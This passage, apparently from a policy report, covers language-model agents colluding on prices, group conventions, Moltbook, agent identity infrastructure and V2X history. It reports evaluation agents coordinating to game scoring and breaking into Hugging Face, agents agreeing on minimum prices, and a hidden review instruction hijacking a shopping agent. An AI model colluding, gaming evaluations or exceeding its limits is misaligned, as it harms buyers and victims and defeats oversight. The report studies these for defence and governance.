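Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period while both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 per period until its rival notices. The rival then cuts its price too, and from then on each earns 4.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the seller cares about later profits and how long it can go unnoticed. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period, so that at δ = 0.9 a profit of 10 next period is worth 9 now. Let *k* be the number of periods before the rival notices. Keeping the price high forever is worth:

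10 / (1 − δ)

Undercutting brings in 16 for *k* periods and 4 after that, which is worth:

(16(1 − δᵏ) + 4δᵏ) / (1 − δ)

High prices can last if the first value is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

δᵏ ≥ (16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 0.5

At δ = 0.9, high prices survive a delay of six periods but not seven:

| Periods before the rival notices | Value of keeping the price high | Value of undercutting |
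|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52 |
| 3 | 100 | 72.5 |
| 6 | 100 | 96.2 |
| 7 | 100 | 102.6 |

If sellers set prices daily but see each other's prices only in a weekly report, a seller can profit by undercutting the others. A shared feed that updates every day removes that gain, even though the sellers never make an agreement. The same feed can help buyers find the cheapest offer, so it could raise or lower prices overall.

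The formula shows that high prices can last once sellers reach them, but not that sellers will reach them. Low prices are stable too, because a seller can't gain by charging more if its rival will keep prices low regardless. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out which outcome real pricing software reaches.

### Language models as sellers

Early experiments used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices high. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether any business would use them.

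Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two pretrained GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for its next decision. The agents had no way to communicate except through their prices, and neither was told that its rival was a program. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

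The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower when the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. A business owner could easily write either version without expecting it to affect competition.

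Reasoning about price wars was part of the cause. The researchers reset runs to an early period and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent then set substantially higher prices. The reasoning is the same as in the example above, where a seller holds back because its rival would respond. The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Both sellers in the example are equally patient and equally well informed, which is unlikely in a real market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these conditions using DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model:

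| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

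Most differences between the sellers weakened the effect, but a difference in model size barely did, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Sellers that differ only in which size of the same model they buy may therefore still end up with high prices.

Having more sellers isn't a reliable safeguard either. Prices were higher with three sellers than with two, then fell with four and five. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports one test with four language-model sellers in a different simulated market, where all four ended up charging the highest price allowed.

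### Hiding prices from sellers

In Bichler and colleagues' market, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, which makes high prices especially hard to sustain. In 25 of 28 pairings of ordinary learning algorithms, prices ended near the competitive level, although some pairs took millions of periods to get there.

The results for language models depended on what the agents could see. When agents saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every period, buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. Buyers kept 95% when agents saw a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 or 50 periods. In a market where the products differed, hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price rise, as did summarising the history. This fits the pricing example, since a seller can't respond to a price cut it doesn't know about.

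But hiding prices doesn't always restore competition. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see everything with one that couldn't see its rival's prices. The agent with less information learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and it raised its prices after its rival did. The price averaged 0.26, while the competitive level was about 0.11. When both agents could see everything, the price averaged about 0.36, the maximum. These were single runs, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat.

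A private channel makes collusion easier. Anthropic put three to eight agents with identical costs in a pricing game and let them exchange private messages. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Matching is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement, because competition would also push sellers with identical costs towards the same price. The effect on buyers depends on how far that price is above cost.

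Agents may also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much to sell of each of several products and ended up dividing the market between themselves.

All these markets were simulated, with demand that followed a fixed formula, but there is some evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues in which pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. If language models work the same way, the first few sellers to use them may have little effect on prices, and the problem would appear only once the models are in common use.

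Regulators would find this kind of coordination hard to prove. If two companies never contacted each other and each told its agent to maximise profit, there would be no agreement to find. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law.

### How groups of agents settle on a convention

Agents can also converge on arbitrary choices, such as what to call something. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each pick one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of its last five encounters but no information that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. Groups of 200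 also reached agreement.

Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't have revealed which letter the group would settle on. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, about what chance would produce. By its third encounter, that share had risen to 56.3%, because the agent reacted differently to the same pattern of matches and mismatches depending on the letter. Each choice of M then made M more likely to succeed in later encounters. A company that tests a single agent for bias could miss a bias that appears only when many agents interact.

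Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents discovered anything. They described the game to a range of models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. The agents may therefore have been reproducing research from their training data.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models played as if they had a single partner. If each agent had stuck with its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. This is a good answer to the data-leakage objection for group-wide agreement. The origin of the behaviour matters less for safety, because agents in real use have been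 trained on the same research.

A few agents that never switch can overturn a convention. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter, and measured what share of the group they had to make up to convert everyone else. It ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with.

It also depends on where the stubborn agents are. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents in which each could interact only with its neighbours. To make this affordable, they used tables of how four models respond to each possible history instead of running the models. In a network of 10,000 agents where a few had many more connections than the rest, the typical share needed to overturn a convention was:

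- 3%, or 300 agents, if they held the best-connected positions
- 16%, or 1,600 agents, if they were placed at random
- 35%, or 3,500 agents, if they held the least-connected positions

In a real system, the best-connected agent might be a popular booking agent or a coordinator that assigns work to hundreds of others. An attacker who took over a few such agents could have more influence than one who registered thousands of new ones. Networks with few connections also took up to twelve times as long to reach agreement, so limiting connections can slow the adoption of both harmful and useful conventions.

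It matters little whether agents settle on Q or M. It would matter more if they settled on their own meanings for "urgent" or "approved", because people who later read their messages might misinterpret them.

### Similar choices without coordination

Agents can look coordinated when they are only alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", without agreeing on it. They ran on the same model and had the same task, so this was closer to a common-cause failure than to coordination. One way to tell the two apart is to stop the agents from observing each other. If they still make the same choice, they weren't coordinating.

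When Anthropic had agents share a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with requests, each trying to get its own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. The remedy for such behaviour may be more coordination, such as a forum where the agents could agree to take turns.

Shared habits can also distort a market. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants chose between offers from businesses. The assistants picked the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever picked the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If real assistants behaved this way, a plumber would gain more from replying a second sooner than from charging less. The tests included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may compare offers better.

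*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeated an experiment in which sellers know more than buyers. Only 50–60% of human sellers took part, while participation among agents was often close to 100%. But the agents' trade was much more concentrated on a few sellers, so more buyers will suffer at once if one of those sellers cheats or fails.

### Was Moltbook an agent society?

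Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Later studies found that people had steered much of the agents' seemingly emergent behaviour, which included debating whether they were conscious, writing manifestos against humanity and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. The studies also found that most of the interaction between agents was shallow.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting on their own. Most run on software that wakes them at regular intervals to check the site, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting the agent. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

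Timing is indirect evidence, because an agent that decides for itself whether to post will also leave uneven gaps. Li looked for further evidence in a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that the irregular posters had attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote or requested particular posts. Other evidence of human control is more direct. A security firm found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's data.

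Agents rarely held real conversations. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human networks.

Sudden changes in what agents did on Moltbook mostly came from the site itself. Agents downloaded a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and followed it. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Anyone who could edit this one shared file could redirect all the agents, including an attacker who gained control of it. An observer who saw only the posts might have thought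 that thousands of agents had spontaneously changed their habits.

Some groups of agents acted together, but usually briefly. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that 98% of the coordinated episodes it detected lasted less than a day. *Governance by Design* (2026) reports a cooperation rate of 6.7% for Moltbook, below the 50% it treats as the sign of a robust capacity to cooperate. It cautions that much of the evidence is preliminary.

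Moltbook is weak evidence about what agents could do with better infrastructure. Its agents had no memory between sessions and little reason to work together, since they gained nothing from a successful conversation. Agents with a common goal and a shared record of their work might behave very differently.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI had meant the agents in its security evaluation to work separately, but about 1,200 used a shared message board and about 700 joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of the incident.

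The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They chose names for themselves, divided up the work and developed conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" for managing shared resources. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others acted as recruiters, persuading agents to risk ruining their own tasks by running experiments that would give the group useful information.

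Many of the agents had a reason to cooperate because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. They tried to find out how the evaluation was scored so they could pass anyway, and this led to the attack. METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

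It's unclear how much the coordination helped. METR concluded that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But the agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict, and by 13 July, the end of the period METR studied, they hadn't found a general way to cheat the scoring. METR's counts are also approximate, because the investigators had more than a thousand very long records to examine and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

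The incident doesn't reveal a flaw in A2A or MCP, because the agents' message board was not a sanctioned protocol. It also doesn't show that agents using A2A for ordinary work would behave this way. These agents came from one developer, faced the same evaluation and in many cases shared an impossible goal. A travel agent and a payment agent from different companies have much less reason to conspire.

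The incident shows that withholding a protocol is not enough to keep agents apart. The agents had no protocol designed for the purpose, but they still obtained a channel, a shared memory, recognisable names and a view of each other's work. A sanctioned channel could make such coordination easier, but it could also make the coordination easier to notice if the channel tied messages to known identities and recorded them. A single incident on an unsanctioned board can't show which effect would be larger.

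## What can infrastructure do that safer individual agents cannot?

Infrastructure can give strangers evidence of who is responsible for an agent, and it can limit or reverse harm from poorly trained agents. A company can make its own agent safer, but not other companies' agents. A shop that receives an order from an agent can't see how its developer trained it.

Chan and colleagues therefore argue that some safety has to come from outside the agent, through what they call "agent infrastructure". They compare it to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. A number plate helps the police find the owner of a car that drove off after a crash, even though it doesn't improve anyone's driving.

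The proposed infrastructure would attribute actions to agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as less mature.

### Attributing actions

An AI agent isn't a legal entity, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to someone's verified legal identity. That identity doesn't have to be public. An intermediary could hold it and release it only when the law requires, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

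Thousands of people may use the same shopping agent, so Chan and colleagues also want an identifier for each running copy. A shop could then block a hijacked copy without blocking the others. The identifier could also link a copy to any sub-agents it created.

Certification adds claims that someone has checked, such as which tools an agent can use. It is only as reliable as the certifier. A company called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal of approval.

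Some agents already sign their web requests. Much as in the Agent Network Protocol, each request includes an address where the operator publishes its public keys, so the website can check the signature. According to the draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a valid signature proves that someone who holds one of the published keys signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that the signature doesn't show that an AI model is involved either, because an ordinary script could use an agent's credentials.

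The minimum signature covers the website's name but not the page or the contents of the request. Someone who intercepts it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can sign more of the request, but they don't have to.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* also lists Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which signs by default, and three companies that check signatures for websites: Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai. These deployments show that signing works in ordinary use, but not that it reduces abuse.

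Agent registries are at an earlier stage. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a root lists the trusted registries, the registries hold agents' records, and services called resolvers copy those records and answer searches. Resolvers leave out agents whose records have expired. The designers tested registration and discovery on an Alibaba Cloud platform. The test shows that an agent can join and others can find it, but it doesn't show that registered agents behave better.

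China has also made agent identity part of its national standards. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the market regulator released seven sub-standards in June, including one on identity codes.

A registry could also help websites notice unusual behaviour. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a card on which an operator states its agent's purpose and expected request rate. If the card lists ten requests a minute and the agent sends 1,000, the website has a reason to block it without working out what the agent is trying to do.

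### Shaping interactions

An agent channel is a separate entrance to a digital service, meant for agents. If self-spreading text were infecting agents, a bank could close its agent channel and keep its website open to people. Closing the channel works only if agents use it instead of the website, so the bank might offer them faster responses or higher limits there. The offer becomes less attractive as agents get better at using ordinary websites.

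Commitment devices help agents make deals when they don't trust each other. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. With an assurance contract, a promise takes effect only if enough others make it too. For example, ten companies' agents could each pledge €1,000 towards a shared security audit, and nobody would pay unless all ten pledged.

Software can enforce the audit agreement because it can count pledges, but it can't check whether a laptop in a box works. Many agreements therefore still need a person or institution to judge the outcome. Commitments can also hurt outsiders, as when sellers' agents use the same tools to bind each other to high prices.

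A delegation credential states what an agent may do on someone's behalf. The mandates in Google's AP2 are an example, and since version 0.2 in April 2026 they have also covered purchases made while the user is away. Suppose Nora wants her agent to buy a laptop for up to €900 overnight:

1. Nora approves an "open" mandate, which contains her limits and her agent's public key.
2. The agent chooses a laptop, and the shop signs the order.
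3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the shop's order.
4. The shop and the company that issues the payment credential check the signatures and Nora's limits.

The hash stops anyone from using the mandates for a different order, and the public key stops another agent from using them. But Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found that an attacker who can't forge a mandate can still manipulate what the agent reads before it signs one. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. There was no complete public deployment to test, so they demonstrated attacks on a system they built.

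### Reporting and reversing harm

A company may never learn about the harm its agent does to someone else. It could find out from incident reports, which both people and agents could file. But Chan and colleagues found that existing AI incident databases accept reports only from people, and that no mechanism commits governments or companies to respond. Agents could also flood a reporting system with convincing false reports, so the system might have to verify who is behind each one.

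A report is of limited use if nobody can tell whose agent caused the harm. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim sees what the agent did, while the company hosting its model sees which account was using the model. In the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed strange behaviour in its evaluation. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

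Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace unregistered agents. An authorised investigator puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a support message, then asks model companies to search their logs for it within a short period. In tests where the operator didn't filter the agent's inputs, the search recovered every planted code.

A dishonest operator can rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, so the researchers also planted features of meaning and style, such as a caller's mood. With five features per conversation, the search found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. If 10,000 other conversations were active, it would wrongly flag about 150. A stricter setting with nine features cut the false matches to 0.2%, or about 20, but found only 79% of the marked conversations.

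An operator who knew the full list of possible features and rewrote them could reduce the 96.4% to 19.2%. The search also can't reach agents whose models run on the operator's own computers. The search can give investigators a list of suspects, but closing an account on a match alone would be unwise.

Reversing an action can reduce the harm before anyone identifies the culprit. Banks can already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts. But nobody can recall a leaked password. Easy reversals could also make users careless, because someone else would pay for their agents' mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms as a remedy. For instance, users could pay the first €50 of each loss.

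### Following one fraudulent order

Suppose Nora's agent buys an €880 laptop at 3 a.m. and has it sent to an address she doesn't recognise. She complains the next morning.

The shop first uses the signature on the web request to identify the company that runs the shopping agent. If the agent hadn't signed the request, an authorised investigator could ask model companies to search for the order number that the agent read on the confirmation page.

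The shop and the payment company then check the mandates. The signatures match the key in Nora's open mandate, and €880 is within her limit. The matching signatures rule out a stranger's agent, unless someone stole the key. If the signatures hadn't matched, the companies should have refused the order.

The mandates show that Nora's agent placed the order, but not why. To find out why, the shopping company needs its own log of what the agent read, which here includes a product review with a hidden instruction to change the delivery address. AP2's signatures don't cover what the agent read, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) found no common standard for what evidence agent payments should leave. It proposes a single bundle containing the mandate, the quote, the payment, proof of delivery and several other records.

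Investigators now need to know who wrote the review. The review site can identify the account that posted it, and a court may be able to obtain the owner's name. If another agent posted the review, investigators have to trace that agent too. They might find only someone who was paid €50 to register an account for a fraudster. They can also investigate the delivery address.

Nora's refund shouldn't have to wait for any of this. If the laptop is still in the warehouse, the shop can cancel the order and return the money. If it has left, someone has to bear the €880 loss. AP2's records are useful evidence in a dispute over who that should be, but *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that the protocol doesn't define reimbursement or dispute resolution. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, another record of what a user authorised, also helps with disputes rather than prevention, according to *Signing the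 Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026).

US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments, but a bank might argue that Nora authorised this one because she authorised the agent that signed it. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Preventing the order would have been much cheaper. If Nora's mandate had restricted delivery to her home, the shop could have refused the new address immediately.

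### Can agents be accountable without surveillance?

An identity system that can trace a fraudster can also trace a whistleblower. Pseudonyms are a partial answer, as they are for cars.

China has built a national system along these lines. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it splits the information between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security knows which person has which reference number, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which number. To identify an agent's owner, a legal authority has to get the number from the Center and then the name from the Ministry. Shops and other services never receive the owner's name, and a leak from one agency wouldn't reveal who owns an agent.

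This protects people better against companies than against the state, which can compel both agencies. The owner isn't told about the trace, and no overseer can currently combine the agencies' logs to look for abuse. Services can also link an agent's visits over time because its public identifier stays the same. He et al., some of whom work for organisations that run the system, acknowledge these limits and concede that cryptographically requiring several independent key holders to cooperate would resist abuse better.

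The paper predates the public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it describes the design but doesn't measure how well it works. Registration was legally voluntary at the time, but that would mean little if most services required it.

### Gatekeepers and agents that stay outside

Whoever controls a registry can shut agents out of the market. In the design tested on Alibaba Cloud, removing one registry from the root's list would hide all its agents from searches. Removal is useful if the registry admits criminals, but unfair to the honest businesses on it. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) also proposes limiting which kinds of agents each search service can show, so approval for manufacturing agents wouldn't cover medical ones. This is sensible, but it gives more power to whoever grants approval.

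Signed web requests need no central gatekeeper, since any operator can publish keys at its own address. But an operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address and start again. A website can reduce the damage by giving newcomers low limits. If each new identity can order at most €100 of goods in its first month, a fraudster needs 100 identities to steal €10,000 worth in that month.

Malicious agents don't have to register. This matters less if services refuse unregistered agents, which is practical on an interface that only agents use. On an ordinary website, most requests are unsigned, and many come from people. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender. A shop that refused every unsigned request would lose most of its customers, and a shop that tried to refuse only unsigned agents would have to recognise agents that imitate browsers. The shop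 could still require a registered identity at the point of payment, where anonymity does the most harm.

### Who pays for it?

Agent developers have to sign requests and websites have to check the signatures, but much of the benefit goes to others, such as fraud victims. The charter of the IETF working group on signed requests acknowledges the extra burden on developers and websites. The group planned to submit its specifications for approval in April 2026, but according to Lumar it adopted its first draft only in September.

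Payment mandates have a similar problem, because they work only where a merchant has adopted them, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out. Reversals can reduce merchants' sales and make demand harder to predict, so merchants may resist them even if customers would gain more than merchants lose. Chan and colleagues see a case for government intervention when that happens.

Security can be hard to add to shared infrastructure once it is widely used. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between internet networks, doesn't verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it offline worldwide. A version that verifies routes exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because each gains little until many others adopt it too.

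Some safeguards avoid this problem. A company that reviews its own agent's actions or makes them reversible benefits immediately, even if no other company does the same. Services such as Cloudflare can also check signatures for many websites at once. This lowers the cost for each site but makes more sites dependent on the same company.

### When the shared service is down

A registry that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A shop that accepts every agent during those hours gives attackers a reason to take the registry offline, while a shop that refuses every agent loses honest customers. It is better to allow what the shop can still verify and delay the rest.

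Under Meunier and Major's draft, a website that can't reach an operator's list of keys must keep its saved copy. Otherwise, an outage at the operator could make every website reject its keys at once. If the list loads but a key is missing, the website must stop accepting that key, because operators withdraw keys by removing them from the list.

A thief can keep using a stolen key until each website refreshes its copy of the key list, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. The draft has no faster way to revoke the key. A thief could also try to prevent the refresh by keeping the list offline, so saved copies need an expiry date.

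How long a shop relies on old information should depend on what could go wrong. During an outage, it could let any agent browse, accept orders of up to €50 from agents it already knows, and hold larger orders until the registry is back online. Staff could approve a few urgent orders themselves, but not thousands. Waymo's staff couldn't keep up when a blackout made its cars request help at the same time.

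## What does the history of vehicle standards show about governance?

The US government reserved radio spectrum for V2X in 1999, yet few American cars have V2X in 2026. One agency controlled the spectrum and another controlled car safety rules, and neither could bring V2X into widespread use alone, though no regulator rejected the technology. Europe tried to settle the choice of radio by law and failed, while China's government picked one and backed it.

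### The United States: one band, two regulators

In June 1998, Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio spectrum, until the start of 2000 to consider what intelligent transport systems needed. On 21 October 1999, the FCC reserved 75 megahertz (MHz) around 5.9 GHz for DSRC, the radio based on Wi-Fi. The FCC's *Dedicated Short Range Communications of Intelligent Transportation Services* (1999) put off the licensing rules because the Department of Transportation was still developing the standards. The FCC (2003) adopted them four years later, on 17 December 2003.

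The spectrum was now available, but no carmaker had to use it. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had the power to require a radio in every new car. In August 2014 it announced that it was working towards such a rule (NHTSA, 2014), and on 12 January 2017 it published the proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017). Carmakers would start installing the radios in 2021 and have them in all new light vehicles by 2023, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *DOT proposes rule to mandate V2V technology in all new light vehicles*. They could use a different type of radio only if it could communicate with DSRC.

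NHTSA received 492 comments. Most organisations supported a mandate, while most individuals worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves. Commenters also warned that NHTSA would have to revisit the proposal if the FCC changed the band.

On 18 November 2020, the FCC opened the lower 45 MHz of the band to Wi-Fi and kept 30 MHz for road safety, where C-V2X would replace DSRC. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) repeats its reasons: DSRC had not come to fruition in 20 years, other technology could provide the same safety features or already did, and the public would gain from faster Wi-Fi. The state highway officials' association and ITS America, which represents road agencies, carmakers and technology suppliers, challenged the loss of the 45 MHz in court and lost in 2022.

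NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023. In its notice (Federal Register, 2023), NHTSA cited the new radio and the FCC's decision as the reasons. The FCC had taken back spectrum partly because cars weren't using it, and NHTSA's proposed rule would have made them use it.

Road agencies and carmakers were also waiting for each other. In a 2022 survey described in ITS America's *Future of V2X in 5.9 GHz Report*, some respondents were taking a "wait and see" approach because the rules were uncertain. Road agencies hesitated to install equipment without a commitment from carmakers. Using C-V2X in the band required a waiver, and the FCC didn't grant the first until April 2023.

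The FCC adopted final rules for C-V2X on 20 November 2024. They limit power and interference and give safety-of-life messages priority, but they don't specify which version of C-V2X to use. The chipmaker Autotalks had warned that three successive releases of the 3GPP standard can't communicate with each other. T-Mobile replied that naming a release would freeze the technology. The FCC wrote that it expects the industry to keep all equipment compatible, but nobody is clearly responsible if the industry doesn't.

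The rules took effect on 11 February 2025 and will end DSRC on 14 December 2026, which will affect few operators. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) reports 124 active licensees nationwide and describes two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse".

In 2026 the federal government pays for trials but doesn't require the radio in any car. Congress could change that in its next long-term transport law. House committees approved three bills in May, according to ITS America's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026). But Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, expects work on a long-term bill to continue in 2027 under a committee with many new members.

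### Europe: agreement on certificates but not on the radio

In March 2019, the European Commission adopted a regulation that would have let carmakers leave out V2X but required any V2X equipment they did install to work with ITS-G5, Europe's version of DSRC. Volkswagen and the chipmaker NXP supported this, while BMW, Deutsche Telekom and Qualcomm preferred C-V2X. The European Parliament let the regulation through, but national governments blocked it in July 2019, with 21 of the 28 against.

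Volkswagen still made ITS-G5 standard in the new Golf. In October 2020, a month before the FCC shrank the American band, the European Commission widened Europe's band from 30 to 60 MHz, some of it for urban rail, without specifying a radio technology. Carmakers have been free to choose since then, and cars with different radio technologies still can't warn each other directly.

Europe had more success with certificates. In 2017 the Commission published a common policy for the authorities that issue them, and it maintains a list of the root authorities that cars can trust. A French car can therefore check a signed warning from a German roadworks trailer. The 2019 regulation would have made this policy binding, but when it failed the policy could continue as a voluntary scheme, because certificates work the same way over either radio.

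### China: one ministry and one radio

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reserved 20 MHz for C-V2X in 2018 and none for DSRC. The ministry oversees both telecoms and carmaking, so it didn't need the agreement of a second regulator with other priorities. Chinese telecoms firms such as Huawei had helped write the C-V2X standard, which probably made the choice easier. In 2024 the government named 20 pilot areas for connected roads and vehicles.

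| Decision | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which frequencies? | FCC | European Commission | Industry ministry |
| Which radio? | FCC: DSRC in 1999, C-V2X in 2020 | Each carmaker | Industry ministry: C-V2X in 2018 |
| Who writes the technical standards? | IEEE, SAE and 3GPP | ETSI and 3GPP | National bodies, building on 3GPP |
| Must new cars have it? | No; NHTSA proposed it in 2017 and withdrew in 2023 | No | No |

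China has since overtaken Europe in shipments of new cars with V2X, so concentrated authority seems to speed up adoption. But shipments don't measure how many crashes the radios have prevented. Such authority also lets a government commit a whole country to a bad design in a single decision.

### The arithmetic of adoption

If a share *m* of vehicles has the radio and they mix evenly with the rest, the chance that both cars in an encounter have it, and can therefore warn each other, is:

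*m* × *m* = *m*²

At 10% adoption, radio covers only 1% of encounters because both cars need one, and at 50% it covers 25%. The first buyer gets no warnings from other cars. Later buyers get more, but each purchase also protects every existing owner, who pays nothing for the added protection. A buyer therefore receives only about half the protection the purchase creates, which is a standard economic argument for a mandate or subsidy.

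Suppose new cars replace 5% of the fleet each year. The table compares a mandate with voluntary adoption in which one new car in three has the radio:

| Years after the start | Equipped under a mandate | Encounters covered | Equipped voluntarily | Encounters covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 6% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 17% | 3% |
| 15 | 75% | 56% | 25% | 6% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 11% |

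The mandate equips three times as many cars as voluntary adoption but covers nine times as many encounters, because both cars must be equipped. Voluntary adoption does better than this comparison suggests when the messages come from traffic lights, or when the equipped cars are concentrated in one region and so meet more often.

The formula also shows why the dispute over radios mattered. If half of all cars are equipped but split evenly between DSRC and C-V2X, two cars that meet can communicate in 0.25² + 0.25² = 12.5% of encounters. If all the equipped cars used the same radio, the share would be 0.5² = 25%.

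A mandate makes drivers pay long before they benefit. American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* lists the government's estimates for the 2017 proposal: $288 per vehicle, about $5 billion a year in costs, and 1,321 lives saved a year, but only by 2051. After five years, buyers would have spent billions on a system that covered 6% of encounters. A regulator would understandably hesitate to defend that, especially if a newer radio might replace the required one.

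### Commit early or wait for something better?

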